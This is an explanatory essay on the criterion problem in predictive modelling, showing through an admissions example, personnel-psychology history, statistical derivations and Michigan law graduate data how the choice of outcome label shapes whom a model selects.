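# Choosing what to predict: learning an objective from outcome labels when the criterion of success is unknown

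## Labels, criteria and the objective a system learns

Universities, employers, banks and hospitals use predictive models to help decide whom to admit, interview, lend to or treat first. To build one, an analyst gathers past cases and their outcomes and has a computer find the pattern that links the two. The model then predicts the same kind of outcome for new cases. Somebody has to choose that outcome first. Often the people in charge can't say which outcome they care about, or nobody recorded it, so they train the model on something else that is in the files. Psychologists who designed hiring tests faced this difficulty in the 1920s, and their field came to call it the criterion problem. Developers of AI systems face it too when they want a system to pursue a goal they can't write down and try to teach the goal through examples of good and bad results.

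Suppose a university admissions office has every former student's application file (school grades, test scores, essays and references) and three later outcomes: average first-year grade, income at 35, and an index of public service. A committee compiled the index from alumni surveys by counting years spent in teaching, government and charity work. The office wants a model to rank next year's applicants, and it can train the model to predict any of the three outcomes. Each outcome would give a different ranking, even though each ranking may predict its own outcome very well. For example, a gifted test-taker who plans to go into finance might rank near the top on predicted grades and income but far down on predicted service.

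### From criterion to result

The standard technique is supervised learning, which means learning from examples with the answers attached. Here each example is a former student. The inputs, x, are the facts in the application file, and the answer, y, called the label, is the outcome the office picked. The program starts with a formula containing adjustable numbers (weights), uses it to predict every student's label, and measures the error, usually as the average squared difference between prediction and label. It then adjusts the weights to reduce the error, and repeats this many times. Analysts hold some students back and test the formula on them, to check that it has picked up a general pattern and doesn't just reproduce the labels it was fitted to. The finished formula, f(x), turns a new applicant's file into a number. With squared error, plenty of data and a flexible enough formula, that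 number is close to the average label among past students with similar files, which statisticians write E[y | x]. If y is income, the number is expected income, and the procedure doesn't take any other outcome into account.

Psychologists worked with simpler formulas of this kind in the 1940s. Robert Thorndike, in a 1949 address to the measurement division of the American Psychological Association, treated selection for a job as a regression equation that predicts a criterion of success in it. The label is only one link in a longer chain:

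| Link | What it is | At the admissions office |
|---|---|---|
| Criterion | What would count as success in the end, whether or not anyone has measured it or agreed on it | Perhaps "graduates who put their education to good use" |
| Label | The recorded outcome that the model learns to predict | First-year grades, income at 35 or the service index |
| Score | The function that the model learns from the label and applies to new cases | A predicted grade, income or service index for each applicant |
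| Decision | What people do with the score | Offer places to the 2,000 highest |
| Result | What follows from the decision, judged by the criterion | What those 2,000 people go on to do |

A label that stands in for a criterion nobody recorded is a proxy. First-year grades are close to the criterion itself if an admissions office only wants students who will cope with the first year, but they are a proxy, and possibly a poor one, if it wants people who will do something useful with a degree. A predicted grade is only a forecast until the office uses it to choose students. Once the office fills its places from the top of the ranked list, the predicted grade becomes a learned objective, because the whole process then works to maximize it.

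Analysts have good tools for checking the step from label to score, such as testing the model on held-back students. They have no comparable tools for checking the step from criterion to label. A model can fit any of the three labels well, so a good fit does not show which one the office should have chosen.

### Three ways of not knowing the criterion

Sometimes people know the criterion but measure it with error. Suppose the office wants only mastery of first-year material, and grades record it imperfectly because of tired markers, lucky questions and flu. Write the label as y = c + e, where c is true mastery and e is noise unrelated to anything in the application x. Then E[y | x] equals E[c | x] plus a constant, and with enough students the model ranks applicants just as it would have with perfect grades. Similarly, Gottfredson (1991) notes in *The Evaluation of Alternative Measures of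 Job Performance* that, with adequate samples, a less reliable measure of success lowers the weights on all hiring tests in proportion, so employers still select the same people. (The weights shrink when success is expressed in standard deviations, because noise inflates the standard deviation.) The remedy for this kind of noise is more data or more careful marking.

In other cases people know what they want but have no record of it. Gottfredson's example is performance in combat, for which an army must usually find a substitute. An admissions office might likewise settle on contribution to medicine over a whole career but have no records beyond age 35. If it trains a model on income, the label y differs systematically from the criterion c. We can write this as y = c + b(x) + e, where b(x) is the average gap between label and criterion for people with file x, and e is the rest of the gap.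 The model learns E[c | x] + b(x), and more data only makes its estimate of that sum more precise. The gap distorts the ranking if it varies with the application, but not if it is the same for everyone or unrelated to the application. For example, if applicants from poor districts tend to go home to practise for low pay, income understates what they contribute and the model ranks them too low. This is label bias, a systematic gap between label and criterion that depends on who is being judged. Gottfredson made the same distinction between bias that correlates with the predictors and bias that doesn't, and warned that in practice it is difficult to know which kind a measure has.

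The hardest case is when nobody has decided the criterion. The trustees may want alumni who give money, the faculty may want scholars, and the legislature that funds the university may want nurses and teachers for the state. The dean of admissions may want all of these without having worked out how much of one she would give up for another. The equation for the label then has no c for the label to differ from. Gottfredson describes something like this as the normal condition of work, since people in the same job quickly find it hard to agree on how to measure good performance in it. Employers can check a hiring test against later performance, but they generally have no "ultimate" standard for checking their measure of performance. She concluded that choosing the measure comes down to economic judgement and social values.

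People easily mistake an undecided criterion for a measurement problem, perhaps because measurement problems have remedies. An early example comes from college admissions. Bingham and Freyd (1926), in a manual for employment psychologists, described how investigators studying the selection of students first used course marks as their criterion and found them unsound. Psychologists then put their tests for students aside for a time and developed a more searching and fairer kind of examination, which Bingham and Freyd judged a vastly better criterion. It was a better measure of achievement in college courses, but no examination could settle whether a college ought to admit the people who will achieve most in its courses.

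To tell whether it lacks information or a criterion, the office can imagine having a complete and accurate biography of every graduate. If its members could then agree on which graduates were successes, they lacked information, but if they would still disagree, they have not decided on a criterion. I expect most real committees would find some of each, in which case the disagreement that remains is the part due to the missing criterion.

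### The criterion problem in personnel psychology

Early evidence showed that choosing a different label means selecting for different qualities. Bingham and Freyd cited a study of taxi drivers in which one test predicted how many accidents a driver would have and another predicted his wages. A company that hired on the first test alone would have chosen different drivers from one that hired on the second alone.

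*Psychological Testing and the Challenge of the Criterion* (National Research Council, 1991) describes a striking case from the Second World War. The US Army Air Force judged its selection tests by whether men completed pilot training. To check the tests, it sent a representative sample of 1,311 applicants into training with no aptitude requirement. Slightly more than 70 per cent failed, including everyone in the lowest of the nine score bands but only 23.9 per cent of those in the highest. The tests thus predicted their label, completion of training, very well. A Navy psychologist, Captain John Jenkins, wanted to know whether the Navy's tests picked good combat pilots or merely good trainees. From the autumn of 1944, his team asked 2,872 experienced pilots in the Pacific to name two men with whom they would gladly fly and two whom they would not want on their wing. None of the tests predicted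 these nominations to any marked degree, and the Army Air Force's own combat measures led to the same conclusion.

That result needs some caution because the nominees had already got through training, so the men whom the tests rated lowest were mostly missing from the comparison, which weakens any correlation. A pilot's standing among his comrades is also a proxy for skill in combat. Even so, nobody could have told from the tests' success at predicting graduation that their link to combat might be so weak. Jenkins concluded in 1946 that criteria do not come ready-made, and that finding a good one may be as hard technically as building the tests. He counted hundreds of articles from 1920 to 1940 on constructing predictors and almost none on what to predict.

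Post-war psychologists used the phrase "ultimate criterion", which the field associates with Thorndike's *Personnel selection* (1949), for the complete final goal of selecting someone. Any available record covers only part of that goal. Bechtoldt (1951) pointed out that when selection happens in stages, the criterion at one stage may serve as a predictor at the next, and only the final measure of success can be called "ultimate". For example, first-year grades are an outcome for the admissions office and an input for the graduate school that reads the transcript three years later.

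In 1950 Hubert Brogden and Erwin Taylor sorted the ways in which a measure can go wrong, in *The theory and classification of criterion bias*. The teaching text of the Society for Industrial and Organizational Psychology, SIOP's *Criterion Theory and Development* (2024), still lists four kinds adapted from their article:

- **Deficiency** leaves out something that belongs in the criterion. First-year grades contain nothing about persistence after college, or about what a student does for anyone else.
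- **Contamination** lets in something that does not belong. Grades also reflect which courses a student chose, how strictly the instructor marks, and whether the student had to work nights.
- **Scale-unit bias** treats unequal steps as equal. A model that minimises squared error on raw income gets most of its error from a few very rich graduates, so those few largely shape the weights.
- **Distortion** gives the parts of a combined measure the wrong weights. The service index has this problem if a year on a charity's board counts as much as a year of teaching.

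Contamination is most harmful when the predictor influences the label. SIOP gives the example of a supervisor who learns that an employee had a top test score and then rates that employee's work more highly. If tutors know which students arrived with the best entrance scores and mark them generously, the entrance scores will predict grades better than they should, and the office will mistake the contamination for accuracy. An Army Research Institute survey of the literature from the early 1950s collected similar complaints. One author called grades a "hodge-podge" of traits of the student, the instructor, the course and the situation. Others objected to income as a criterion, arguing that employers rarely give raises for merit and that pay depends on the type of work.

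Brogden and Taylor also proposed the "dollar criterion", a way to combine the parts of a criterion. According to the Army Research Institute survey, an analyst studies the job to find every product and behaviour that affects the organisation's efficiency, uses cost accounting to value a unit of each, multiplies by the amount each worker produces, and adds up the results. Suppose a claims clerk settles ten more files a week than a colleague, each worth $8 to the firm, and makes two more errors, each costing $15. The clerk is worth $80 − $30 = $50 a week more. The sum is a composite, a label made by weighting and adding several outcomes, and its weights come from the firm's accounts. This works to the extent that the firm agrees its goal is money. The admissions office has no such accounts. To put its three outcomes on one scale, it would need a dollar value for a year of public defence work,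 and if it were willing to use the salary as that value, it could have trained on income in the first place.

The choice of label matters less when the possible outcomes are correlated. Viswesvaran and Ones (2025), in *Perspectives on Models of Job Performance*, point out that different facets of job performance correlate positively, which suggests a general factor behind them, and that a rater's overall impression of a worker cannot by itself explain this factor. A model trained on one facet would therefore pick up some of the others too. How much depends on the size of the correlations. Two outcomes that correlate at 0.3 share only 9 per cent of their variance, and a list ranked by one will look quite unlike a list ranked by the other. The finding also concerns facets of performance in a job, whereas grades, income and public service are outcomes from different parts of a life. Data on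 actual graduates would be needed to establish how closely those correlate.

Austin and Villanova (1992), in *The Criterion Problem*, reviewed the debate from 1917 onwards and noted that most, if not all, of the field's pioneers had addressed it. They also observed that several groups use criteria for different purposes, which include testing theories of work, administering staff and giving feedback. A measure that suits one use may suit another badly, so the right criterion depends on its purpose. This helps to explain why 75 years of effort produced no single answer.

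### Rewarding A and predicting A

In 1975, the management scholar Steven Kerr brought a related problem to a much wider audience with *On the folly of rewarding A, while hoping for B*, which he updated in 1995. Kerr starts from the observation that most organisms find out which activities are rewarded and then do them, or pretend to, often to the near exclusion of everything else. An organisation that rewards A while hoping for B should therefore expect A. At the university, this problem would begin when applicants learned what the model scores highly and rebuilt their applications around it.

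Kerr's remedy was to align rewards with the behaviour the organisation wants. *On the folly of hoping for A* (2008) objects that much of the later accounting literature reduced this advice to incentive pay, as if measuring the behaviour and paying for it were enough to get it. Similarly, a university could find the perfect label and still get poor results, for instance because it teaches badly.

A model can fail in the way Kerr described even when nobody is responding to a reward. Mullainathan and Obermeyer (2021), in *On the Inequity of Predicting A While Hoping for B*, adapted his title to describe algorithms that learn to predict a mismeasured proxy. Using examples from health care, they argue that such algorithms can reproduce racial bias and spread it at scale, through a mechanism that is harder to detect than other sources of algorithmic bias. Even if applicants to the university knew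 nothing about the model and behaved as before, an office that predicted income while hoping for service would still admit the wrong people by its own standards.

People settle on A partly because it is convenient. In the 1960s the psychologist Rains Wallace complained that his colleagues concentrated on criteria that were "predictable rather than appropriate", a line that the National Research Council quotes with approval. *Risks and Opportunities in Human-Machine Teaming in Operationalizing Machine Learning Target Variables* reports a recent experiment that found the same tendency among people building models. In it, 48 participants chose a label to stand for an abstract concept with the help of a system that recommended candidates. Depending on the version, the system recommended labels close in meaning to the concept, labels that a model could predict well, or labels that offered the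 best trade-offs between the two. Quick rounds of trial and error made the search more efficient, but they also strengthened the participants' tendency to favour labels that the model predicted well, even when these did not fit the goal. Systems that estimated and displayed each label's relevance reduced the tendency. Such estimates could help an office that knows what it wants and needs a proxy for it, but they offer much less to an office whose members still disagree about what admission is for, because estimating relevance requires a stated goal.

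## Why accuracy cannot show which label is right

Accuracy compares the model's score with the label and does not involve the criterion, so a label that a model predicts well can still be the wrong one. People favour such labels because a good fit feels like evidence that the label captures something real. A short derivation shows what the model learns, and why neither more data nor a better model corrects for a wrong label.

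### What a model learns from squared error

Suppose three former students had identical application files and earned $40,000, $50,000 and $90,000 at age 35. The model has to make the same prediction for all three. In thousands of dollars, a prediction of 50 gives squared errors of 100, 0 and 1,600, for a total of 1,700. A prediction of 60, the mean, gives 400, 100 and 900, for a total of 1,400, which is the lowest possible.

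The same holds for any label Y and file X. Write m(x) for E[Y | X = x], the average label among people with file x. For any prediction a,

E[(Y − a)² | X = x] = E[(Y − m(x))² | X = x] + (m(x) − a)².

Expanding the square also produces a cross term, 2(m(x) − a) · E[Y − m(x) | X = x], but this is zero because deviations from a mean average to zero. The first term on the right does not depend on a, so the error is smallest when a = m(x), which is why the trained score comes close to E[Y | X].

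Now write V for the criterion (the earlier equations called it c). Since Y = V + (Y − V), taking averages gives

E[Y | X] = E[V | X] + E[Y − V | X].

The office wants the first term. The second is the average gap b(x) from the earlier equations, and the model learns both because the training data doesn't separate them.

For example, suppose that income understates what graduates from poor districts contribute by $15,000 each, and that their incomes have a standard deviation of $30,000. The standard error of their estimated average income is $3,000 with 100 graduates and $300 with 10,000, but the understatement is $15,000 in both cases. As the machine-learning textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) puts it, "A poor target variable cannot be ironed out with additional data." A more accurate model can even make the ranking worse. If none of a formula's inputs reveal an applicant's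 district, it can't penalise applicants for where they come from. A formula that picks up the district will predict income more accurately, but it will rank applicants from poor districts too low.

Many labels are a plain yes or no, such as whether a student graduated, and then the errors are wrong entries. Suppose clerks enter a share α of true failures as successes and a share β of true successes as failures. The model learns

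P(Y = 1 | x) = α + (1 − α − β) · P(V = 1 | x).

As long as α and β add up to less than 1, the probability of a positive recorded label rises with the true probability, so the ranking stays the same even though the probabilities are wrong. If α and β depend on x, the ranking may change. *Ground(less) Truth* (2023), which classifies such errors, also treats a uniform error rate as a smaller threat, because an analyst can still learn an unbiased estimate of the true outcome from the flawed labels.

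### A perfect fit to the wrong label

Suppose that success after college, V, depends equally on knowledge, K, and initiative, I, so that V = (K + I)/2. K and I are independent, each has a variance of 1, and the application shows both. The office has no record of V but has two candidate labels, an examination that measures K exactly and a mentor's verdict equal to V plus pure noise.

Analysts usually report accuracy as R², the share of the label's variance that the score accounts for. A model trained on the examination finds K in the file and predicts held-back students perfectly, so R² = 1. Its score is K, and the correlation between that score and the criterion is

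Cov(K, V) / (SD(K) × SD(V)) = 0.5 / (1 × √0.5) ≈ 0.71.

The variance of V is 0.5. If the mentor's noise has a variance of 1.17, even a perfect prediction of V accounts for only 0.5/1.67, or 30 per cent, of the variance in the verdicts, so R² can't exceed 0.3 on average. But the noise is unrelated to the file, so as the number of students grows, the model converges on V itself. A linear formula fitted to just 100 students would typically correlate with V at about 0.99.

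An office that chose the label with the higher held-out R² would choose the examination. Suppose it can admit a tenth of its applicants. It would admit an applicant with K = 2 and I = −2, who is exactly average on the criterion, because only about 2 per cent of applicants have a higher K. It would reject an applicant with K = 0.5 and I = 2, who is in the top 4 per cent on the criterion.

Low accuracy isn't a sign of a good label either, as two more labels show:

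| Label | Held-out R² in the limit | Correlation of the score with V |
|---|---|---|
| K | 1 | 0.71 |
| K plus noise | 0.3 | 0.71 |
| V | 1 | 1 |
| V plus noise | 0.3 | 1 |

R² does help with narrower questions. If the office knew that two labels both equalled V plus noise, the one with the higher R² would be less noisy, and the office would need data on fewer students. R² also shows which of two models predicts a given label better.

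The office could also check whether a label predicts other outcomes that ought to be related to it. *Toward Operationalizing Pipeline-aware ML Fairness* (2023) describes this as a simple test of a label's predictive validity and leaves fuller protocols for assessing labels to future work. The test can mislead if the office applies it to the raw labels. Suppose a second mentor's verdict also equals V plus noise of the same size, unrelated to the first mentor's noise. The second mentor's verdict correlates at 0.39 with the examination and at only 0.30 with the first mentor's verdict, so the examination again looks like the better label. The order reverses if the office compares the trained scores instead, because the score trained on the first mentor's verdicts no longer contains that mentor's noise. That score correlates with the second mentor's verdict at 0.55, and the score trained on the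 examination correlates with it at 0.39. Comparing the scores gives the right answer here only because the second mentor's verdict reflects V, which the office has to know from another source.

### What several labels can reveal

With three or more labels and some assumptions about their errors, an analyst can work out how closely each one tracks a common cause that nobody has recorded. Suppose each label is a multiple of V plus an error, and the errors are unrelated to V and to one another. The correlation between any two labels is then the product of their correlations with V. If labels 1 and 2 correlate at 0.48, labels 1 and 3 at 0.40, and labels 2 and 3 at 0.30, the squared correlation of label 1 with V is

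0.48 × 0.40 / 0.30 = 0.64,

so label 1 correlates with V at 0.8. The same sum gives 0.6 for label 2 and 0.5 for label 3. Statisticians call V a latent variable in this setting, and the equations that connect it to the labels a measurement model.

The result depends on the errors being unrelated. Suppose labels 1 and 2 are grades and income, and family wealth raises both without raising V. That might increase their correlation from 0.48 to 0.60. The calculation then gives grades a correlation of 0.89 with V, although the true correlation is still 0.8. The analyst would get no warning unless the calculation produced an impossible value, such as a correlation above 1, because three correlations always determine three unknowns exactly. With four or more labels, some patterns of shared error produce a visibly poor fit, but an error common to all the labels still can't be distinguished from V.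 For instance, three different examinations in first-year subjects would yield a very good estimate of K, and a score trained on that estimate would still correlate with V at 0.71.

*Fair inference on error-prone outcomes* (Boeschoten, van Kesteren and colleagues, 2020) applies a measurement model to data on patients whom a commercial program had ranked by predicted health-care cost. In the model, facts about a patient in one year affect an unobserved variable, health, in the next. Health then affects eight proxies, including cost, blood pressure, cholesterol and the number of chronic conditions. The model assumes that the proxies are independent of one another given health, that all relationships are linear, and that the residuals are normally distributed. Under these assumptions, it identifies each patient's expected level of the shared variable.

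Among patients with the same score based on cost alone, Black patients had more chronic conditions than white patients. Adjusting that score for race narrowed the difference only slightly, while a score for latent health narrowed it much more. This is encouraging but not independent confirmation, because the number of chronic conditions was one of the eight proxies used to fit the model. The independence assumption also looks doubtful, because two of the proxies, health-care cost and avoidable health-care cost, plainly overlap, and patients who seldom see a doctor will have both lower bills and fewer diagnoses.

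The model can detect a proxy that is out of line with the others. When Boeschoten and colleagues let cost differ by race at the same level of health, the model fitted significantly better, and the estimated gap in cost was about 22 per cent. But the model infers health from the eight proxies together, so if all of them understated illness in the same people, it would estimate those people to be healthier than they are.

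### What a few correct labels add

A developer may have several sources of cheap, imperfect labels, known as weak supervisors, such as small models, rules of thumb and hurried experts, and want to train one model, the student, on a weighted mixture of their labels. *Accuracy Is Not Value* (Li and Cai, 2026) shows that giving the most accurate supervisors the most weight can go badly wrong, for a reason closely related to the split between random and systematic error. The student reproduces the part of a supervisor's error that the student's formula can represent and filters out the rest. In one of the paper's examples, the supervisors have an average squared error of 5 in two situations, but the student's squared error is 6 when it can represent the largest error and 3 when it can't.

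Li and Cai prove that even an unlimited supply of unlabelled cases can't show which situation the developer is in. Their example has three inputs, u, z and v, which are independent coin flips worth +1 or −1. The student can use u and z but not v. One supervisor labels every case 2u + z + v and the other labels it −2u + z − v. If the truth is ½u + v, the best mixture gives the first supervisor a weight of 5/8. If the truth is −½u − v, it gives that supervisor 3/8. The developer sees the same inputs and labels in both situations, so can't tell which weights are right.

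They then work out what further information would settle the matter:

| What the developer has | What it identifies | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Unlabelled cases only | How far the supervisors and their students disagree | The best mixture, and whether a student will beat the mixture it learns from |
| The exact rule that turned the truth into each supervisor's labels | The part of the truth that the rules preserve | Anything that all the rules erase, which may or may not affect the choice |
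| At least three supervisors, with each one's error unrelated to the predictions of students trained on the others | Everything needed to choose the mixture except one number | That number, and whether the student will beat the mixture |
| A sample of cases with correct labels, possibly with random noise | Both the best mixture and whether the student will beat it, more precisely as the sample grows | Sampling error |

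Fairly few correct labels may be enough. With m supervisors and no other assumptions, the expected loss from imperfect weights is at most proportional to (m − 1)/n, where n is the number of correct labels, regardless of how many inputs the student uses. These results hold for squared error and for students whose predictions are a linear function of the labels they train on. The experiments are all synthetic, and a developer can't use unlabelled cases to check the assumptions in the second and third rows. In a constructed set of supervisors, accuracy and value to the student had a rank correlation of only 0.34 when the errors were strongly structured and 0.70 when they spread evenly in all directions. Li and Cai leave open how often real supervisors have such strongly structured errors.

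To get correct labels, the admissions office would need to know V for some graduates. It might get close by asking a panel of professors to read full biographies of a few hundred graduates and judge whether each one put their education to good use. *Design-Based Supervised Learning with Noisy Human Labels* (Chew and Williams, 2026) offers a method for using such rulings. Suppose a program labels 20,000 alumni records, readers check a random tenth of them, and the panel rules on a random quarter of that tenth, or 500 records. The method predicts the panel's ruling for every record, then corrects the predictions using the records that people examined. Each record has a 1/10 × 1/4 = 1/40 chance of receiving a panel ruling, so each ruling stands for 40 records. Because the office set those chances itself, the corrected averages and regressions are right in large samples, whatever errors the program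 and the readers make. In simulations where the readers' labels were informative, the method's typical error was 10 to 17 per cent lower than the error from using the panel's rulings alone.

Chew and Williams define the true label as the one the panel would assign under its protocol, and the guarantee applies to labels defined this way. They add that a claim about anything else requires a separate assumption, that the protocol captures the thing of interest. If the professors overvalue academic careers, the method will still accurately estimate what share of the 20,000 alumni they would judge successful, but that estimate will reflect their bias.

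### When nobody has decided the criterion

All these methods assume that V has a definite value for each graduate, even if nobody knows it. Suppose instead that the office agrees that success is a mixture of knowledge and initiative but has not agreed on the proportions, so that V = wK + (1 − w)I with w undecided. The files and the R² of 1 are the same whatever w is, but the correlation between success and a score trained on the examination depends on w. For a dean who cares only about knowledge, w = 1 and the examination is a perfect label. The correlation is 0.71 for a trustee who weighs the two equally and zero for a donor who cares only about initiative.

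Changing w doesn't change the files, so the files can't be evidence for one value of w over another. An AI system that tries to infer a goal from recorded behaviour meets a similar difficulty. Using a panel doesn't solve this problem, because if each member scores graduates by their own w and the office averages the scores, the resulting label uses the panel's average w. Whoever picked the panel has in effect picked the criterion.

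The core of the argument that choosing a label is a value judgement is that predictive accuracy can't show which label is right. A model needs a number for every past case, and several numbers may fit a word like "good" while favouring different people, so someone needs a reason for thinking that one matters more. *Problem Formulation and Fairness* (2019) makes this point about hiring, where machine learning requires an explicit, measurable definition of a good employee but the meaning of "good" is not self-evident. *FairTargetSim* (2024) calls the definition of a good employee or student a "value-laden process" and presents a tool for exploring it. The user defines two labels from real psychometric test data, and the tool trains a model on each and shows how the two models differ in fairness and performance.

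An organisation with a settled aim may still have to make a value judgement when it chooses a label. If a firm wants only profit, finding the best available stand-in for profit seems to be an empirical problem, and *Problem Formulation and Fairness* observes that choosing a label is often a choice between outcomes recorded more or less accurately. But the firm made a value judgement when it settled on profit, and it may face another one later. The same paper points out that an employer may find a second label that serves its business at least as well and disadvantages fewer people from a protected group. Profit alone then gives the employer no reason to prefer the fairer label.

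### Could a learning algorithm be free of values?

Philosophers disagree about whether the step from label to score can be free of values once someone has chosen the label. In *Are Algorithms Value-Free?*, Johnson argues that it cannot, even in principle and with an ideal engineer. She sets aside the choice of problem, where she thinks everyone agrees that values play a part, and considers only the inference from data to prediction.

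Johnson notes that any finite set of data fits many different patterns, so an engineer needs a further standard, such as a preference for simple patterns, and has to justify it. She argues that the justification will eventually depend on what the program is for, which is a social matter. Standards that look purely technical can also carry social assumptions. Her example is the sleeping drug Ambien, which American regulators approved in 1992 after trials that ignored average differences in metabolism between men and women. Treating everyone alike was simpler, and for about twenty years doctors prescribed women nearly twice the dose they should have had.

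Johnson also argues that how sure one needs to be before accepting a conclusion depends on how bad it would be to be wrong. A program that detects people might be good enough at 75 per cent accuracy if it switches on office lights, but not if it steers a car. A defender of value-free algorithms can reply that the program should only report probabilities and leave the decisions to its users. The philosopher Richard Rudner answered a version of this reply in 1953, arguing that stating a probability already means accepting a claim about the evidence. Others deny that stating a probability involves accepting anything. Johnson does not settle this dispute, but she thinks that programs that only report probabilities would be of very limited use.

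Dotan (2020), in *Theory Choice, Non-epistemic Values, and Machine Learning*, reaches a similar conclusion from the "no free lunch" theorem, which is roughly that no learning method does better than any other on average across all possible problems. Dotan infers that predictive accuracy alone can't justify preferring one theory to another, and that values other than the pursuit of truth are the natural way to make the choice.

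Sterkenburg, in *Values in Machine Learning*, thinks both arguments are too hasty. The strong form of the theorem weights every possible world equally, including all those in which the past is no guide to the future, which amounts to assuming that learning is impossible. A weaker form shows that every method needs assumptions beyond the data, but these can be ordinary beliefs about the subject. In 1989, for example, Yann LeCun and colleagues built a program to read handwritten postcodes. They designed it on the assumption that a feature worth detecting in one part of an image is probably worth detecting elsewhere, because they thought this was true of images.

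Sterkenburg nonetheless agrees that no real algorithm is free of values, since engineers also make choices that the evidence does not determine. LeCun's team, for example, minimised squared error rather than the number of misread digits, because their training method needs a smooth measure of error. Brown reports in *For Values in Science* that nearly all philosophers who work on the subject consider value-free science an untenable ideal, although defences of it keep appearing.

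An admissions office can mostly ignore this dispute, because even a perfectly value-free learner would return E[Y | X] for whichever Y the office supplied. The exception is the measure of error, which Johnson and Sterkenburg both discuss as a point where values can enter, and which affects what the office selects for. The three graduates in the earlier example shared a file and earned $40,000, $50,000 and $90,000. Suppose three others shared a different file and each earned $55,000. A model that minimises squared error learns the mean, so it ranks an applicant with the first file higher, at $60,000 against $55,000. A model that minimises absolute error learns the median, so it ranks the same applicant lower, at $50,000 against $55,000. The label is income in both cases, but the office still has to decide whether it prefers a chance of one very high earner or three people who all do fairly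 well.

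## How grades, income and service diverge among graduates

If the same people did well in grades, income and service, an admissions office could train its model on any of the three and get much the same ranking. In *Michigan's Minority Graduates in Practice*, Lempert, Chambers and Adams (2000) measured all three among University of Michigan Law School graduates and compared the results with the test scores and college grades that the school had partly relied on to admit them.

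The school has several aims. The faculty wrote in its 1992 admissions policy that it looked for people likely to become respected lawyers, leaders of their profession, "significant contributors to legal scholarship and/or selfless contributors to the public interest". Lempert chaired the committee that spent most of a year on the policy, so the wording was probably careful, but "and/or" leaves unclear whether a graduate should excel in one field or do well in several. Suppose one graduate rates 9 out of 10 as a practitioner and 1 for public service, and another rates 5 for each. The first is more successful if excellence in one field is enough, the second is more successful if a graduate has to do reasonably well in both, and they tie if the office adds up the ratings.

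### The Michigan survey

In late 1997 and early 1998, the researchers mailed a questionnaire to 2,144 people from the classes of 1970 to 1996. They wrote to every black, Latino and Native American graduate they could trace, whom they call minority graduates, and to a sample of white graduates, deliberately including extra people with low law school grades. They also surveyed some Asian graduates but left them out of most of the analysis. They mainly wanted to find out how minority students fared after law school, at a time when the school was defending its affirmative action policy in court.

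They summarised each graduate's academic record at admission in an index. They ranked everyone in the sample by score on the Law School Admission Test (LSAT) and again by undergraduate grades, then added the two percentile ranks, which gives a number from 0 to 200. They compared the index with final law school grades and three later outcomes:

- **Income**, on a logarithmic scale, so that a rise from $50,000 to $100,000 counts as much as a rise from $200,000 to $400,000.
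- **Career satisfaction**, the total of a graduate's ratings of several aspects of work, with overall satisfaction counting double.
- **Service**, a points index. Graduates got one point for each of eight kinds of involvement, such as electoral politics or charities, up to five for sitting on the boards of non-profit organisations, up to three for mentoring younger lawyers and up to ten for pro bono (free) legal work.

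| Correlation between | 1970s classes | 1980s classes | 1990–96 classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Index and law school grades | 0.63 | 0.66 | 0.62 |
| Index and income | 0.04 | 0.08 | 0.00 |
| Index and satisfaction | 0.04 | −0.04 | 0.04 |
| Index and service | −0.19 | −0.09 | −0.22 |
| Law school grades and income | 0.22 | 0.20 | 0.14 |
| Law school grades and service | −0.15 | −0.09 | −0.13 |
| Income and satisfaction | 0.27 | 0.14 | −0.04 |
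| Income and service | 0.11 | 0.13 | 0.07 |
| Satisfaction and service | 0.12 | 0.16 | −0.01 |

The index accounted for about 40 per cent of the variance in law school grades but less than 1 per cent of the variance in income. The later outcomes were also only weakly correlated with one another. If income and service both followed bell curves and correlated at 0.1, about 13 of every 100 graduates in the top tenth for income would also be in the top tenth for service, compared with 10 if the two were unrelated.

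A model trained on law school grades would therefore give the index heavy weight, while a model trained on income would give it almost none. The income model would probably use gender and age at entry instead. In the researchers' regressions, these two factors explained a further 2.2 per cent of the variance in income after adjustment for years since graduation, and the index explained 0.2 per cent. Men earned more, and people who started law school later earned somewhat less, so the model would tend to rank an older woman below a younger man with the same test score and grades. A model trained on satisfaction would have almost no useful predictors, because nothing the researchers took from the admissions files significantly predicted satisfaction.

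The weak correlation between income and satisfaction hides two stronger patterns. Among graduates in the same kind of job, those who earned more were more satisfied. But graduates in government, education and public-interest law earned much less than those in private practice and were more satisfied. Income might therefore be a tolerable proxy for satisfaction among lawyers in similar jobs but a poor one across the whole profession.

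Much of the negative correlation between the index and service comes from a difference between white and minority graduates. Over the whole period, the median white respondent scored at the 94th percentile nationally on the LSAT and the median minority respondent at the 66th, while minority graduates scored higher on service. Among minority graduates alone, the correlations between the index and service were −0.07, 0.01 and −0.09, and among white graduates they were −0.02, −0.02 and −0.17. None of the six differed significantly from zero. A model trained on service without information on ethnicity might still learn to favour low scores as a stand-in for ethnicity.

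### Selecting for compensating strengths

All these people had already got into a very selective school, and a narrow range of scores weakens correlations. Personnel psychologists have a standard correction for this, known as the correction for restriction of range. If r is the correlation among admitted students, and applicants' scores have a standard deviation u times as large, the correlation among applicants is

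u × r / √(1 + (u² − 1) × r²).

If applicants' scores are twice as spread out as graduates' scores (u = 2), correcting for the narrower range raises the index's correlation with law school grades from 0.63 to 0.85, but its correlation with income only from 0.04 to 0.08. Applicants' scores would have to be five times as spread out for the correlation with income to reach about 0.2. The narrow range therefore can't be the main reason the index failed to predict income, especially since it predicted law school grades quite well in the same sample.

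The formula wrongly assumes that the school selected on the index alone. Michigan filled half of most classes largely by index score. For the remaining places, it considered the applicants with the next highest scores, two for each place, and told its admissions officer to ignore the index and look at the whole applicant. In a reply to critics, Lempert and colleagues add that the school almost always rejected applicants with an index below a certain level and almost always admitted those with a very high one. Someone with a middling score therefore needed another strength to get in, such as an outstanding reference or a record of leadership.

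Suppose that test scores and other strengths vary equally among applicants and are unrelated, and that a school admits those with the highest sum of the two. Test scores affect grades, other strengths affect service, and both affect income equally. Luck also affects all three.

| Correlation of test score with | All applicants | Top third admitted | Top tenth admitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other strengths | 0 | −0.56 | −0.71 |
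| Grades | 0.70 | 0.62 | 0.60 |
| Income | 0.50 | 0.22 | 0.14 |
| Service | 0 | −0.24 | −0.29 |

Among those admitted, people with lower test scores are stronger in other ways, or they wouldn't have got in. These other strengths raise their incomes, which hides most of the benefit of a high test score. The same strengths make high scorers look less public-spirited by comparison, although test scores and service are unrelated among applicants. The last column resembles the Michigan results fairly closely.

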